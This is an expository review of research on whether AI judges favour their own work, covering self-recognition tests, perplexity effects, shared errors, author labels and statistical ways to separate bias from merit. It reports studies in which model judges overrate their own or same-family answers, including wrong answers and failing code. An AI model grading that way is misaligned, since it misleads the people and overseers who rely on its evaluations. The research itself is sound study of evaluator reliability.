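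Another check needs no human raters. Suppose GPT-4 gives its own summaries a score of 0.8 against GPT-3.5's, and GPT-3.5 gives its own 0.6 against GPT-4's. The scores add up to 1.4, so for some articles each model must prefer its own summary, and they can't both be right. The real scores also added up to more than 1. This is evidence of bias between models, but the check can't test for bias against the human summaries because the people who wrote them didn't judge any summaries.

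### Training a model to recognise itself

To find out whether recognition causes self-preference, Panickssery and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to pick out their own summaries, then measured recognition and preference on new articles. As controls, they trained other copies to pick the summary that was longer, had more vowels or was more readable. They trained further controls to answer at random or always answer "1". The table shows GPT-3.5's scores when trained and tested on CNN/Daily Mail.

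| Training | Recognition | Preference |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.48 | 0.43 |
| Recognise own summary (10 examples) | 0.59 | 0.49 |
| Recognise own summary (500 examples) | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Pick the more readable summary | 0.62 | 0.63 |
| Pick the longer summary | 0.17 | 0.19 |
| Pick the summary with more vowels | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| Always answer "1" | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Recognition and preference rose together. The effect carried over to the other collection. After training on BBC summaries, GPT-3.5 scored 0.74 for recognition and 0.75 for preference on CNN/Daily Mail. Panickssery and colleagues conclude that better recognition probably leads to stronger self-preference. The controls show the same relationship between recognition and preference, which they take as a sign that the training itself didn't distort the result.

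The controls better support a simpler explanation, that a model trained to answer one prompt could repeat its trained answer to the other without having acquired a preference. The recognition and preference prompts had much the same wording, and both required a "1" or a "2". The model trained to pick the longer summary rarely chose its own, whether the prompt asked which one it had written or which one it preferred, most likely because it kept picking the longer one. The model that always answered "1" is also on the line because averaging over both orders gives it 0.5 on any question.

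This can't explain everything, because recognition training also changed the marks from 1 to 5 that GPT-3.5 gave to individual summaries. The researchers calculated the share of the combined marks that went to the model's own summary, so equal marks give 0.5. Against human summaries from the BBC, recognition training raised GPT-3.5's share from 0.53 to 0.75. But training it on readability instead of recognition raised the share to 0.62, an increase about two-fifths as large.

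The results for Llama 2 are weaker still. The paper reports that both models reached over 90% accuracy at recognition after 500 examples, but its tables show no score above 0.80 for any Llama 2 model trained on recognition.

The researchers also labelled each summary with its author, sometimes swapping the labels. With BBC summaries, GPT-4's preference for its own fell from 0.73 with correct labels to 0.32 with swapped ones, and GPT-3.5's fell from 0.61 to 0.46. Swapping the labels made little difference with CNN/Daily Mail summaries, and Llama 2's preference hardly changed with either collection. So GPT-4 can favour a text because a label identifies the text as GPT-4's, though the name "GPT-4" may also suggest quality. The test can't show that GPT-4 recognises its own summaries without labels, or that it prefers them for that reason.

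Panickssery and colleagues acknowledge in their preprint that their experiments support the causal claim "without fully validating it". That is a fair assessment, although later papers often cite the result less cautiously.

### Do models just claim the best answer?

Recognition and preference could also go together because a model that cannot tell which text it wrote may pick the one it rates highest as its own.

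Davidson, Surkov and colleagues (2024) found evidence for this in *Self-Recognition in Language Models*, using a test modelled on banks' security questions. Ten models wrote questions meant to produce answers they could recognise as their own, such as a request to invent an entity and describe three of its powers. All ten then answered the questions without being told the purpose. Finally, each model was shown a question with two, three or five answers and had to pick its own.

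When Davidson and colleagues asked models which answer they had written, some did well and others did worse than chance. Claude 3 Opus picked its own answer over GPT-3.5's 88% of the time, while GPT-3.5 picked its own over Claude's only 30% of the time. Weaker models generally picked stronger models' answers as their own. The pattern was much the same when the models were asked which answer they preferred.

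A model can appear to recognise its own writing when it is only claiming the text it thinks is better. Suppose three models agree that A writes best, B second best and C worst. Each is shown its own text beside one of the others' and claims the better one. A will pick its own text every time, and so appear to have perfect self-recognition, while B will pick its own half the time and C never.

Panickssery and colleagues' results look rather similar. GPT-4, whose summaries people liked best, was the best at recognising its own, while Llama 2 couldn't tell its summaries from those of the two stronger models. If the models also judged the human summaries to be the worst, that would explain why all three could most easily rule those out as their own.

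Still, a few models in Davidson and colleagues' test may have recognised their own answers by more than quality. Llama 3 70B often opened with a compliment or enthusiasm about the question, and Claude 3 Opus often opened with a partial refusal. Both were much better at finding their own answers when these habits were present. Without them, when answers were limited to 100 words, Llama still picked its own 67% of the time and Claude 62%. Both were also among the stronger models, so this could again be a preference for good answers.

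### Ten models that rarely named themselves

Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thyself?*, tested ten newer models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each wrote 100 texts of about 100 words and 100 of about 500 words. Every model then read all the texts and answered two questions about each: whether it had written the text, and which of the ten models had.

When asked whether they had written a text, the models were right on average 82% of the time for short texts and 72% for long ones. A model that always said no would have been right 90% of the time. When asked which model had written a text, they were right 10% to 11% of the time, and guessing would give 10%. Only four of the ten models ever named themselves as the author of a long text, and only five as the author of a short one. GPT-4.1 always named itself, so it was right only about its own texts.

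Instead, the models credited 94% of the short texts and 98% of the long ones to GPT or Claude, which had written only 40%. In the reasoning that Bai and colleagues could read, models often described these families as top-tier and associated good writing with them. This resembles the habit of claiming the best answer as their own, except that here the models credited it to well-known families.

Bai and colleagues conclude that self-recognition is probably not the main cause of self-preference, since a model can't favour text for being its own without recognising it. But the test may have missed some ability to recognise it. To choose the right name, a model has to identify its own name as well as its style. GPT-5 sometimes dismissed "gpt-5" as a fake name because it had not learned of any such model, so it was very unlikely to choose that name even if it recognised the style. GLM-4.5 called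 itself Claude half the time when asked who it was. In one case, GPT-5 also denied writing a text because it wasn't certain.

### Why the format of the test matters

*Self-Generated Text Recognition* (St. Amand, Canavan and colleagues, 2026) compared the main test formats using up to 21 models and four kinds of text, from summaries to computer code. Accuracy was typically higher when a model compared two texts than when it judged one, and it varied considerably between kinds of text. Comparing two texts gives a model more information, but also makes it easier for the model to pick the better text.

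St. Amand and colleagues used ratings from Arena, a website where people vote on models' answers, to see how much of the apparent recognition was really a judgement of quality. In the main pairwise test, each 100-point lead in rating over the other author raised a model's accuracy by about 15 percentage points. Differences in rating accounted for roughly a quarter to a third of the variation in accuracy. Most models were still expected to beat chance at equal ratings, so quality doesn't seem to explain all of the recognition. But the researchers didn't control for the length of the texts, which can also reveal the author.

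Ackerman and Panickssery (2024), in *Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8b-Instruct*, show how much text length can affect whether a model recognises its own writing. Llama 3 8B could at first tell its own texts from those of people and, on three of four collections, from those of other models. When the researchers trimmed all the texts to the same length, it largely lost the ability to tell its texts from those of other chat models, though it could still tell them from human writing.

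The chat version of Llama 3 also had some success at recognising its own writing when shown a single text. It was right 57% to 66% of the time on three collections of texts and 52% on the fourth. The base version, which had not yet had the training that turns a model into a chatbot, was right about 50% of the time. Ackerman and Panickssery think the chat version learned its own style during that training.

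However, a model that can tell its text from a person's but not from another chatbot's may only recognise chatbot writing. Inside Llama 3, the researchers found a pattern of activity that was stronger when the model correctly identified a text as its own. Adding this pattern could make the model claim almost any text, and removing it cut its claims from about 50% to under 30%. But the pattern was strongest for cheerful, conversational texts and weakest for unpleasant or technical ones, so it seems to reflect how a chatbot should write more than Llama 3's own writing in particular.

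The choice of comparison texts explains much of the disagreement between the studies. Panickssery and colleagues found that models recognised their own writing best when it was compared with human texts, while Davidson and colleagues and Bai and colleagues used only texts by AI models. *Using LLMs to Detect LLM-Generated Texts* (2026) cites an experiment by Leinonen and Denny in which the wording of the question, the length of the text and instructions about style also affected how well GPT-4o detected its own writing.

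### Information that doesn't reach the answer

A model may also process a difference between its own texts and other authors' without using it in its answer. In *Cognitive Surgery*, Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2025) gave three small models, built on Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek, one text at a time and asked whether they had written it. The models were right only 39%, 49% and 49% of the time, but their internal activity differed clearly between their own texts and those of other authors.

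The researchers found the main patterns of model activity for each kind of text and checked which patterns a new text matched better. They altered the model's activity to make it give the corresponding answer, and accuracy rose to 83%, 66% and 88%. The Qwen model reached 99.5% when distinguishing its own texts from human ones but only 66% when distinguishing them from Llama's, which again suggests that telling machine from human writing is easier than telling one model's writing from another's.

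Zhou and colleagues call this "implicit territorial awareness", but the name overstates what they found. A model that processes style will respond differently to texts in different styles, whoever wrote them, and the Qwen model's activity also separated human texts from ChatGPT's, though it had written neither. The researchers had to label which texts were the model's own. The experiment therefore shows that the models had enough information to recognise their texts, but not that they connected it with themselves. It is unknown whether this information affects their marks, but a judge could respond to a familiar style without being able to identify the text as its own.

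A model might have another clue about whether it wrote a text when the text is part of the same conversation. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, inserted the out-of-place word "bread" into a reply by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1. In its next message, Claude called the word an accident. But when Lindsey also altered Claude's earlier internal activity to represent bread, Claude accepted the word as intended. The text of the conversation was the same in both cases, so Claude must have drawn on its earlier internal activity as well as the text.

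Lindsey stresses that such abilities are very unreliable. They are also of little use to most AI judges, which read a work in a fresh session with no earlier activity to consult. Even when St. Amand and colleagues presented texts as the model's own earlier replies, accuracy was typically lower than when they put the texts in the user's message.

### The newest models can name the company

The poor results of 2025 are already partly out of date. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave current models stories, news articles and opinion pieces by 34 AI models and asked which model had written each one. For texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, Claude Fable 5.2 named the right company 99.8% of the time, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon about 98%, and GPT-6.1 Sol only 59%.

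They were much worse at naming the exact model. Across all the texts, Fable 5.2 was right for 11% and Opus 5.5 for 6%. Opus 5.5, which came out in September 2026, never correctly named any of the 24 models released that year. If these judges favour what they recognise, we should expect a preference for their own model family more than strict self-preference.

Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon attributed at least 89% of the texts by Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, to Claude. Desai and colleagues link this to reports that Moonshot trained its models on Claude's output. A Claude judge that favours Claude's writing might therefore favour Kimi's too.

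The models seem to know the styles of well-known chatbots, as a keen reader knows those of well-known novelists, and probably have no special insight into their own writing. Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon recognise writing from each other's companies as well as from their own, and they describe each company's style similarly. They describe Claude as putting spaces around its dashes, for example, and GPT as leaving out the comma before "and" in a list.

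Desai and colleagues asked the judges which model wrote a work, not whether they had written it themselves, and didn't ask for marks. Their study therefore shows that some current judges could identify their own company's work, but it doesn't show whether they use that ability when grading.

### Can recognition cause favouritism?

St. Amand and colleagues provide better evidence on this than the original experiment. They trained three small models to recognise their own texts, then had them rank several models' answers to 805 instructions. After training on pairs of chatbot answers, GPT-OSS 20B moved its own answers up by an average of 0.76 places, and Qwen 3.0 30B moved its own up by 0.45. The models were not simply repeating a trained reply, because ranking a set of answers is quite different from choosing "1" or "2". But the third model, Llama 3.1 8B, moved its own answers down in five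 of seven versions of the experiment.

The researchers also trained GPT-OSS to claim Qwen's texts as its own, after which it ranked Qwen's answers 1.14 places higher. Qwen, trained to claim a larger GPT-OSS model's texts, ranked that model's answers 0.33 places higher. St. Amand and colleagues argue that if the first training had merely made the models more sensitive to style, they wouldn't have shifted their preference towards the model whose texts they falsely claimed.

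This test leaves another explanation open. Qwen's text was always the correct choice during training, so GPT-OSS may have learned that texts like Qwen's are good answers, regardless of who wrote them. To separate the two explanations, researchers could train GPT-OSS to pick out Qwen's texts when asked "which of these did Qwen write?". If it then ranked Qwen's answers as highly as it did after learning to claim them as its own, the claim of authorship would have made no difference.

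So training some models to recognise their own work can make them favour it, directly or indirectly. This doesn't show that recognition explains favouritism in ordinary judges, which have had no such training. When those judges identify a text as their own, they often seem to do so because they already rate it highly. Other causes, such as familiar wording, could lead a judge to favour its own work without recognising it.

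### Would a model recognise its own picture?

Self-recognition is more complicated for pictures than for texts. When a chatbot sends a written request to a separate image generator, the chatbot supplies the idea and perhaps some of the composition, but the generator produces the lines, colours and textures. Two generators could turn the same request into very different pictures. The chatbot might recognise its idea in both, but it would have no reason to find the style of either familiar unless it had learned what that generator's pictures usually look like. Even then, it would be recognising another model's style.

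A unified model both reads and draws pictures, so a picture it draws is more clearly its own work, but the two abilities may still be partly separate. According to *SelfThinker* (2026), some unified models process words and pictures as a single stream, while Janus and Janus-Pro use different components to encode pictures for reading and for drawing. *Modal Aphasia* (2025) describes how Janus-Pro connects its image components to one shared language model. Because Janus-Pro reads pictures through a different component from the one it uses for drawing, drawing a picture might not help it recognise that picture later.

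Some tests do show unified models their own pictures, but for other purposes. In *A Model-Internal Protocol for Assessing Multimodal Models as Integrated Systems* (2026), a model describes a picture, draws a new one from its description, and then answers questions about the new picture. *UniCorn* (2026) has a model draw a picture from written instructions and then checks whether the model can recover the content of those instructions from the picture. A model could do well on both tests without recognising the pictures as its own, because it could give the same answers about another model's picture of the same scene.

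A model can detect that a picture is AI-made without being able to tell whether it made the picture itself. Suppose a model labels as its own 80% of the pictures it made, 78% of other generators' pictures and 10% of human ones. It is good at spotting AI pictures but can barely tell its own from other generators'. If it claimed only 15% of the other generators' pictures, the results would be much better evidence of self-recognition. As with self-preference, only a test that includes other models' pictures can distinguish these cases.

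The drawings in *PainterBench* would also suit this test, because each model chose its own lines. Researchers would need to account for each model's favourite subjects. GPT-6 Astra drew so many snails that it could find many of its own drawings by claiming every snail. Researchers would also need to compare drawings that people rate as equally good, since a model that claims the best picture as its own can appear to recognise its work.

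## What besides recognition could make a model favour its own work?

A judge could overrate its own work without knowing who wrote it. It might give high marks to wording it finds easy to predict, or repeat its own mistake when it checks an answer. A label that names the author can also change the marks, even when it is false. All three effects could influence the same judge, but they lead to different predictions about whose work it will overrate.

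### Familiar wording

A language model writes by picking likely words one after another. If it also gives higher marks to texts made up of likely words, it will favour its own work and similar work by people or other models.

Researchers measure how predictable a text is to a model with perplexity:

perplexity = exp(−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n)

Here p₁ is the probability the model gives the first word, p₂ is the probability it gives the second word after seeing the first, and so on for all n words. (In practice, models work with pieces of words.) If the probabilities for a three-word answer are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, the perplexity is 4, the same as if there had been four equally likely options for each word. If every word had a probability of 0.5, the perplexity would be 2. Lower perplexity means the text is more predictable to the model.

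*Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri, 2024) proposed that self-preference comes from this kind of familiarity. The researchers had models choose between pairs of chatbot answers that people had already voted on. For six of the judges, they also calculated each answer's perplexity, which is lower when the model finds the text more predictable. Four of the six favoured the answer with lower perplexity more strongly than people did. Most of the judges did so to about the same degree whether or not one of the answers was their own. Since each model's own answers had lower perplexity on average, a preference for predictable text would be enough to produce self-preference.

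Wataoka and colleagues couldn't test their perplexity explanation on GPT-4, the judge with the strongest self-preference in the experiment, because they couldn't obtain its perplexities. GPT-4 agreed with people 94.5% of the time when they preferred its answer, but only 42.5% of the time when they preferred the other one. One of the four judges that favoured low-perplexity answers, an early open model called oasst-pythia-12b, slightly underrated its own answers, which the explanation doesn't predict.

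A larger test supports part of the explanation. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had models from four families judge one another's answers, but not their own. On average, answers received 6.7 percentage points more support from a judge in the same family than from the other judges. They were also more predictable to that judge, with a perplexity of about 2 compared with 4 for answers from other families. Controlling for predictability reduced the estimated family preference by 61%, but the rest remained statistically significant. The researchers don't claim that familiarity causes 61% of the preference, because a judge might find the same answers both easier to predict and better for some other reason.

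To show cause and effect, researchers need to change a text's perplexity without changing its meaning. *Perplexity Trap* (Wang, Dai and colleagues, 2025) came close to this with search models. It used Llama 2 to rewrite documents at different "temperatures", a setting that controls how often a model picks less likely words. Rewrites with lower perplexity got higher relevance scores. The paper then estimated the effect of perplexity for six search models on three collections. The effect was negative, meaning that lower perplexity raised scores, and statistically significant in 10 of the 18 cases, but in only one of the six that involved scientific papers. The estimate also assumes that AI rewriting affects the score only through perplexity. If rewriting also makes a document clearer, the estimate wrongly counts that benefit as an effect of perplexity.

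Perplexity doesn't explain every preference. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) examines a judge that compared answers in different languages. The correlation between the judge's preferences and the difference in perplexity was only about −0.3 to −0.4, and the judge still favoured English when the difference in perplexity was the same.

Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, reject the familiarity account more firmly. Ten recent models each chose 20 ingredients for a story from the same list of 200 prewritten sentences, and did this 30 times. The choices were distinctive enough for a simple program to identify the model 50.7% of the time, compared with 10% by chance. All ten models then scored the sets without being told who had chosen them. Seven gave their own sets a higher average, but this was mostly because some models chose better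 sets. After the researchers allowed for quality and strictness, and left out two judges that gave nearly everything the same marks, the advantage was 0.003 points on a seven-point scale. (With those two included, it was 0.18.)

Chae and colleagues go too far in arguing that familiarity should have produced self-preference here, since a judge should find its own choices the most familiar. Every model chose from the same sentences, so none of the wording was its own, and perplexity measures wording. The result is better evidence that self-preference depends on how a model writes than that familiarity plays no part.

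### Can a picture be familiar?

A judge that produces only text assigns no probability to lines or colours, so perplexity can't apply directly to the pictures it rates. A similar effect could arise in the component that turns a picture into numbers. Researchers have tried to extract a kind of likelihood from those numbers by rescaling them and treating pictures near the centre of the collection as more likely. *Whitening Inverts the Hierarchy* (2026) notes that researchers already use this score to detect AI-generated images. But it argues that a common way of training such components doesn't determine how far a picture lies from the centre, so a high-scoring picture may not be one the component has learned to treat as typical.

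Xu and colleagues found a hidden feature of AI pictures, which shows that a search model can favour such pictures without calculating the probability of any pixel. Their finding doesn't show that the model favours them because they are familiar.

A unified model that draws by predicting a picture piece by piece assigns a probability to each piece. Researchers could use these probabilities to calculate each drawing's perplexity, then check whether perplexity predicts the model's scores better than it predicts people's scores. Even then, a model with separate components for drawing and viewing might not use those probabilities when it judges.

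### Making the same mistake twice

A model that gets a question wrong will often get it wrong again when it marks the answer. Feng's *Self-Preference Undermines LM Evaluation* gives the example of a question about how a ship in a science-fiction story found its way through an alien cosmos. One model answers that the crew calculated the route, and another that they sighted alien stars. If the judge has already misread the story in a way that favours one answer, it will probably find that answer more convincing, whoever wrote it. This may also be why Gemini gave full marks to its own caption about beehives that weren't there.

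*Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* (Mahbub and Feng, 2025) tested this with questions about passages of around 4,200 words. Each model chose one of four options and gave a reason. A model acting as judge then compared its own answer with another model's. The most useful cases are those where the judge's answer was wrong and the other was right, because choosing its own was then clearly a mistake.

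Mahbub and Feng first tried to disguise the judge's answer by having another model replace two words with synonyms. The table shows the results for four of the judges before and after the change.

| Judge | Preferred its own wrong answer | Recognised its own answers when asked |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 73% → 66% | 8% → 7% |
| Kimi K2 | 71% → 68% | 67% → 66% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 72% → 69% | 76% → 73% |
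| GLM-4.5-Air | 39% → 36% | 46% → 43% |

Changing the wording made the judges slightly less likely to favour their own answers, but three of the four still chose their own wrong answer about two-thirds of the time. The drop doesn't seem to be due to the altered answers being worse. Human raters saw no difference between the original and altered answers, and the new wording had much less effect on judges that hadn't written either answer.

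Mahbub and Feng conclude that the synonyms worked by making the answers harder to recognise. The table gives this limited support, since recognition fell by only one to three percentage points. Mistral hardly ever recognised its own answers, yet preferred its own wrong ones more often than any other judge in the table. Familiarity could also explain the effect. A synonym picked by another model is probably less predictable to the judge than the word it replaced, so the change may have raised the answer's perplexity as well as disguising its author.

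Next, each judge paraphrased the other model's answer, so that both answers were in the judge's own style. Judges then chose their own wrong answers more often than before, although self-preference should have disappeared if style were its only cause. Mahbub and Feng suggest that once the styles matched, the judges favoured the answer they agreed with.

Mahbub and Feng then tried to set a judge's preference for its own style against its preference for answers it agrees with. They had the judge write a reason for the other model's correct option, and the other model write one for the judge's wrong option. The three stronger judges became more likely to choose the correct option when it came with their own reasoning. Mahbub and Feng take this as a sign that these judges recognise and favour their own writing. But a stronger model may also write a better argument, and a good argument for the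 right answer ought to persuade a judge.

Shared error can affect even tasks with exact rules. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, asked models whether computer code would pass particular tests. When code failed a test, GPT-5 was 20 times as likely to judge wrongly that it passed if GPT-5 had written the code as if an unrelated model had. This isn't very surprising, because a model that could see the fault would probably not have written it. The ratio also looks large because GPT-5 seldom missed other models' faults. In addition, the problems GPT-5 gets wrong are likely to be hard to check.

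The main weakness of the evidence for shared error is that question difficulty could also explain it. When a judge's own answer is wrong, the question is probably hard for that judge, and it might have preferred any wrong answer. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists? (2026)*, as Chae and colleagues summarise it, attributes almost 90% of measured self-preference to judges' uncertainty about quality. A simple check would be to replace the judge's answer with another model's answer that makes the same mistake. If the judge favours it just as often, authorship does not affect the preference.

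An image judge and an image generator can also favour the same kinds of picture. *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (2026) studies the LAION-Aesthetics Predictor, a model that scores how attractive a picture is. In two art collections, the predictor gave its highest scores to realistic landscapes, cityscapes and portraits by Western and Japanese artists. Developers use it both to select training pictures for generators such as Stable Diffusion and to score AI-generated images. A generator trained on pictures the predictor scores highly has an advantage when the predictor scores its output, even though the predictor doesn't generate pictures and so has no work of its own to favour.

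### What happens when a label names the author?

In their second experiment, Chae and colleagues told the judges which model had supposedly chosen each set of story ingredients. They paired a set chosen by the judge with one chosen by another model, using pairs that the judge had marked similarly when there were no labels. They presented each set both as "your own selection" and as the work of "another language model", so half of the labels were false.

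The "own" label raised the average score by 0.43 points on the seven-point scale compared with the "other" label. The real author made no significant difference. All ten judges gave higher scores under the "own" label, but they differed in how the gap arose. The table shows how far the labels moved six of the judges' scores from those they gave without labels.

| Judge | "Your own selection" | "Another language model" |
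|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +0.30 | −0.34 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | +0.13 | −0.52 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | +0.44 | +0.10 (not significant) |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | +0.28 | −0.02 (not significant) |
| GPT-5.5 | −0.02 (not significant) | −0.34 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −0.19 | −0.38 |

The effect was weaker and less consistent when the same models judged research proposals. The "own" label raised overall scores by about 0.2 points on a ten-point scale but lowered feasibility scores by about 0.1.

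Labels can't explain self-preference in a blind test, because the judge doesn't see any. They matter when a system tells a model that it is reviewing its own draft. Chae and colleagues cite an experiment by Saraf and colleagues in which the label "Claude" raised scores and the label "Gemini" lowered them. This looks more like an effect of reputation than of self-preference.

Labelling a text as human-written has a larger effect. *The human-authorship halo* (Haverals and Martin, 2025) used Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, which tells one trivial story in 99 styles. People and AI judges compared 30 of his versions, in English translation, with AI versions and chose the better example of each style. They saw no labels, correct labels, or labels that swapped the human and AI authors. The table shows how often they chose the AI version.

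| Judges and AI texts | No labels | Correct labels | Swapped labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 556 people, texts by GPT-4 | 55.3% | 47.8% | 61.5% |
| 13 models, texts by GPT-4 | 49.4% | 29.8% | 64.1% |
| 14 models, texts by all 14 | 54.5% | 39.9% | 65.7% |

For GPT-4's texts, swapping the labels changed the AI judges' choices by 34.3 percentage points and people's by 13.7. Plain labels such as "AI-authored" and "Human-authored" had a similar effect on the models, so the result doesn't depend on Queneau's fame.

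The judges' reasons changed with their choices. One exercise bans the letter "e", and GPT-4's version broke the rule nine times. AI judges chose that version in 29% of runs when it was labelled AI and 64% when it was labelled human. Among people, 39% chose it under the AI label and 18% under the human label. Each figure comes from fewer than 40 answers, but the rule is easy to check, so the models' leniency towards supposedly human writing is hard to defend as a matter of taste.

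Haverals and Martin suggest that models learn this prejudice from human writing that criticises AI work and from training that rewards them for following human preferences. This is plausible, but their experiment didn't vary the training, so it can't confirm the explanation.

### Why hiding the author can reverse the preference

When nobody names the author, AI judges often prefer AI-written work. In *AI–AI bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025) had models choose between two products, two scientific papers or two films, one described by a person and the other by an AI model. With GPT-4's descriptions, the models chose the AI-described product 89% of the time, while people chose it 36% of the time. The differences were smaller for papers (78% against 61%) and films (70% against 58%). Only 13 people took part, and they could also say that they had no preference, so the exact size of the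 gap is uncertain.

These results are compatible because the text and the label can change a judge's score in opposite directions. Suppose that smooth, predictable wording adds 0.3 points to an AI text's score, and the label "AI-generated" lowers it by 0.5. The AI text then leads by 0.3 when the label is hidden and trails by 0.2 when it is shown, even though the judge responds to the wording in the same way both times.

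The 14 models in Haverals and Martin's larger experiment showed this reversal, choosing AI texts slightly more than half the time without labels and about 40% of the time with correct labels. The slight preference without labels isn't necessarily a bias, since people also chose GPT-4's texts slightly more than half the time. But the reversal means that a judge's preference for work labelled as human is no evidence that it will assess human work fairly in a blind test.

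### What each cause predicts for drawings

A hypothetical unified model rates drawings without being told who made them. When it draws a bicycle, it often attaches the chain to the front wheel, and it doesn't notice this mistake in other drawings either. For each cause, the table shows how the model's marks should compare with those of human raters if that cause acted alone.

| Drawing | Familiarity | Shared error | Label |
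|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own, in its usual style, with no mistake | Too high | Fair | Fair |
| A person's, in the same style, with no mistake | Too high | Fair | Fair |
| A person's, in an unusual style, with the chain on the front wheel | Too low | Too high | Fair |
| A person's, in an unusual style, with no mistake | Too low | Fair | Fair |

Familiarity should distort ratings of originality the most, because it would raise the marks of typical drawings when the question calls for unusual ones. Shared error should matter more for drawings of real objects than for abstract drawings, which contain fewer mistakes for the judge to overlook. The label would affect the mark only if the prompt named the artist. "You drew this" would then probably raise the mark, while "an AI drew this" would lower it compared with "a person drew this".

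The person's drawing in the model's usual style is the most informative of the four. If the model overrated its own drawing but marked the person's fairly, none of these causes would account for the difference, and recognition would become a much more likely explanation.

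## How can bias be told apart from a correct judgement that one's own work is better?

A model that writes the best answers should choose its own answers most of the time, so a high rate of choosing itself does not by itself prove bias. In the story-ingredient experiment by Chae and colleagues, Kimi K2.6 scored its own sets 1.09 points higher than other models' sets, the largest gap of any judge. But nearly every other judge also rated Kimi's sets among the best.

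To find bias, researchers need evidence of the work's quality that doesn't come from the judge. Even with that evidence, comparing totals can mislead them.

### Seventy choices, sixty-five deserved

Suppose a judge compares its own answers with a rival's in 100 pairs and picks its own in 70. Independent checks find its own answer better in only 65. It is tempting to conclude that the judge got five pairs wrong, but the five is only a difference between two kinds of error. All four of these invented judges picked their own answer 70 times:

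| Judge | Wrongly picked its own | Wrongly picked the rival's | Total wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| As accurate as possible | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Fairly accurate | 15 | 10 | 25 |
| Ignores the answers and picks its own 70% of the time | 24.5 on average | 19.5 on average | 44 on average |
| As inaccurate as possible | 35 | 30 | 65 |

In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues call it "unearned credit" when a judge picks its own answer although the other is better, and "unrecognized merit" when it rejects its own answer although that one is better. These errors cancel out in the total, so a judge that picks its own answer in five more cases than it should could be nearly always right or could be ignoring the answers entirely. Researchers therefore have to check each verdict separately. They also have to find out why the judge got some wrong, since it might have made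 the same mistakes about anyone's work.

### Questions with a right answer

Some tasks have answers that a program can check. In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) used mathematics problems, multiple-choice knowledge questions and programming tasks. Eleven models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families each compared their own answers with those of seven other models, in both orders. The researchers then looked at the pairs in which exactly one answer was right.

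The strong models were mostly right when they favoured their own answers. When the largest Qwen model picked its own answer to a mathematics problem in one of these pairs, that answer was correct about 97% of the time. Models that solved more problems were also better judges, with correlations between 0.71 and 0.90 depending on the task.

But when the same Qwen model's answer was wrong and the other was right, it still picked its own 86% of the time in mathematics and 73% of the time on knowledge questions. Weaker models generally did this less. The two results are compatible because a strong model is seldom wrong. Suppose its answer is the right one in 95 of 100 pairs, and the other answer is right in the remaining five. If it picks itself in all 95 and in four of the five, 96% of its choices of itself are correct, but it has still favoured itself in 80% of the cases where it was wrong.

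Stronger models are better judges overall, but they are worse at picking the other answer when it is better than their own. This doesn't necessarily mean that they are more biased, since they fail mainly on the hardest questions.

### Does another model's mistake do just as well?

Roytburg and colleagues tested whether difficulty is the explanation by repeating four earlier experiments with an extra comparison. Whenever a judge's own answer was worse than a competitor's, they replaced it with another model's answer that was also worse than the competitor's. The table shows some of the results, measured as the average probability that the judge gave to the worse answer.

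| Judge and task | Probability given to its own worse answer | Difference from another model's worse answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B, knowledge | 62.0% | +19.3 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B, knowledge | 65.4% | +23.3 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B, knowledge | 35.5% | +0.3 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B, mathematics | 32.9% | −4.7 points |
| GPT-4, CNN news summaries | 49.2% | −17.8 points |

Roytburg and colleagues estimated from 37,448 comparisons that uncertainty explains almost 90% of measured self-preference. This makes the remaining bias sound smaller than it is, because a judge that chooses at random picks its own worse answer half the time, and the calculation counts all of those choices as measured self-preference. A judge that picks its own worse answer 60% of the time and other models' worse answers 50% of the time has a bias of ten percentage points, but that is only a sixth of its measured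 self-preference.

The differences in percentage points are more useful, and on knowledge questions they remain large for the strongest models. Shared error probably doesn't explain them all, because the results were similar, though less precise, when the researchers used only replacements that gave the same wrong answer as the judge.

On the news summaries, however, GPT-4 was less likely to choose its own worse summaries than other models' worse summaries. This weakens the case for self-preference that Panickssery and colleagues made with the same kind of material. But the result comes from 59 pairs, and GPT-5 rather than people decided which summaries were worse.

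Chen and colleagues found that judges favoured their own wrong answers less when they reasoned step by step before deciding. In the repeated experiments, which added the extra comparison, reasoning did not consistently reduce this bias and seemed to increase it in some Qwen models.

Not every experiment with checkable answers finds self-preference. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) cites one by Guey and Bougault that used a program to decide whether answers were valid and found no self-preference in four mid-range model families. However, the experiment could have missed an effect smaller than 13 percentage points.

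### Marking against a checklist

A judge might show less favouritism when it answers narrow yes/no questions than when it gives an overall verdict. Pombal and colleagues tested this with 12 models that both produced and marked the work. They used the programming tests on which GPT-5 missed many of its own faults, and 541 writing tasks with instructions such as "no commas", which a program can also check.

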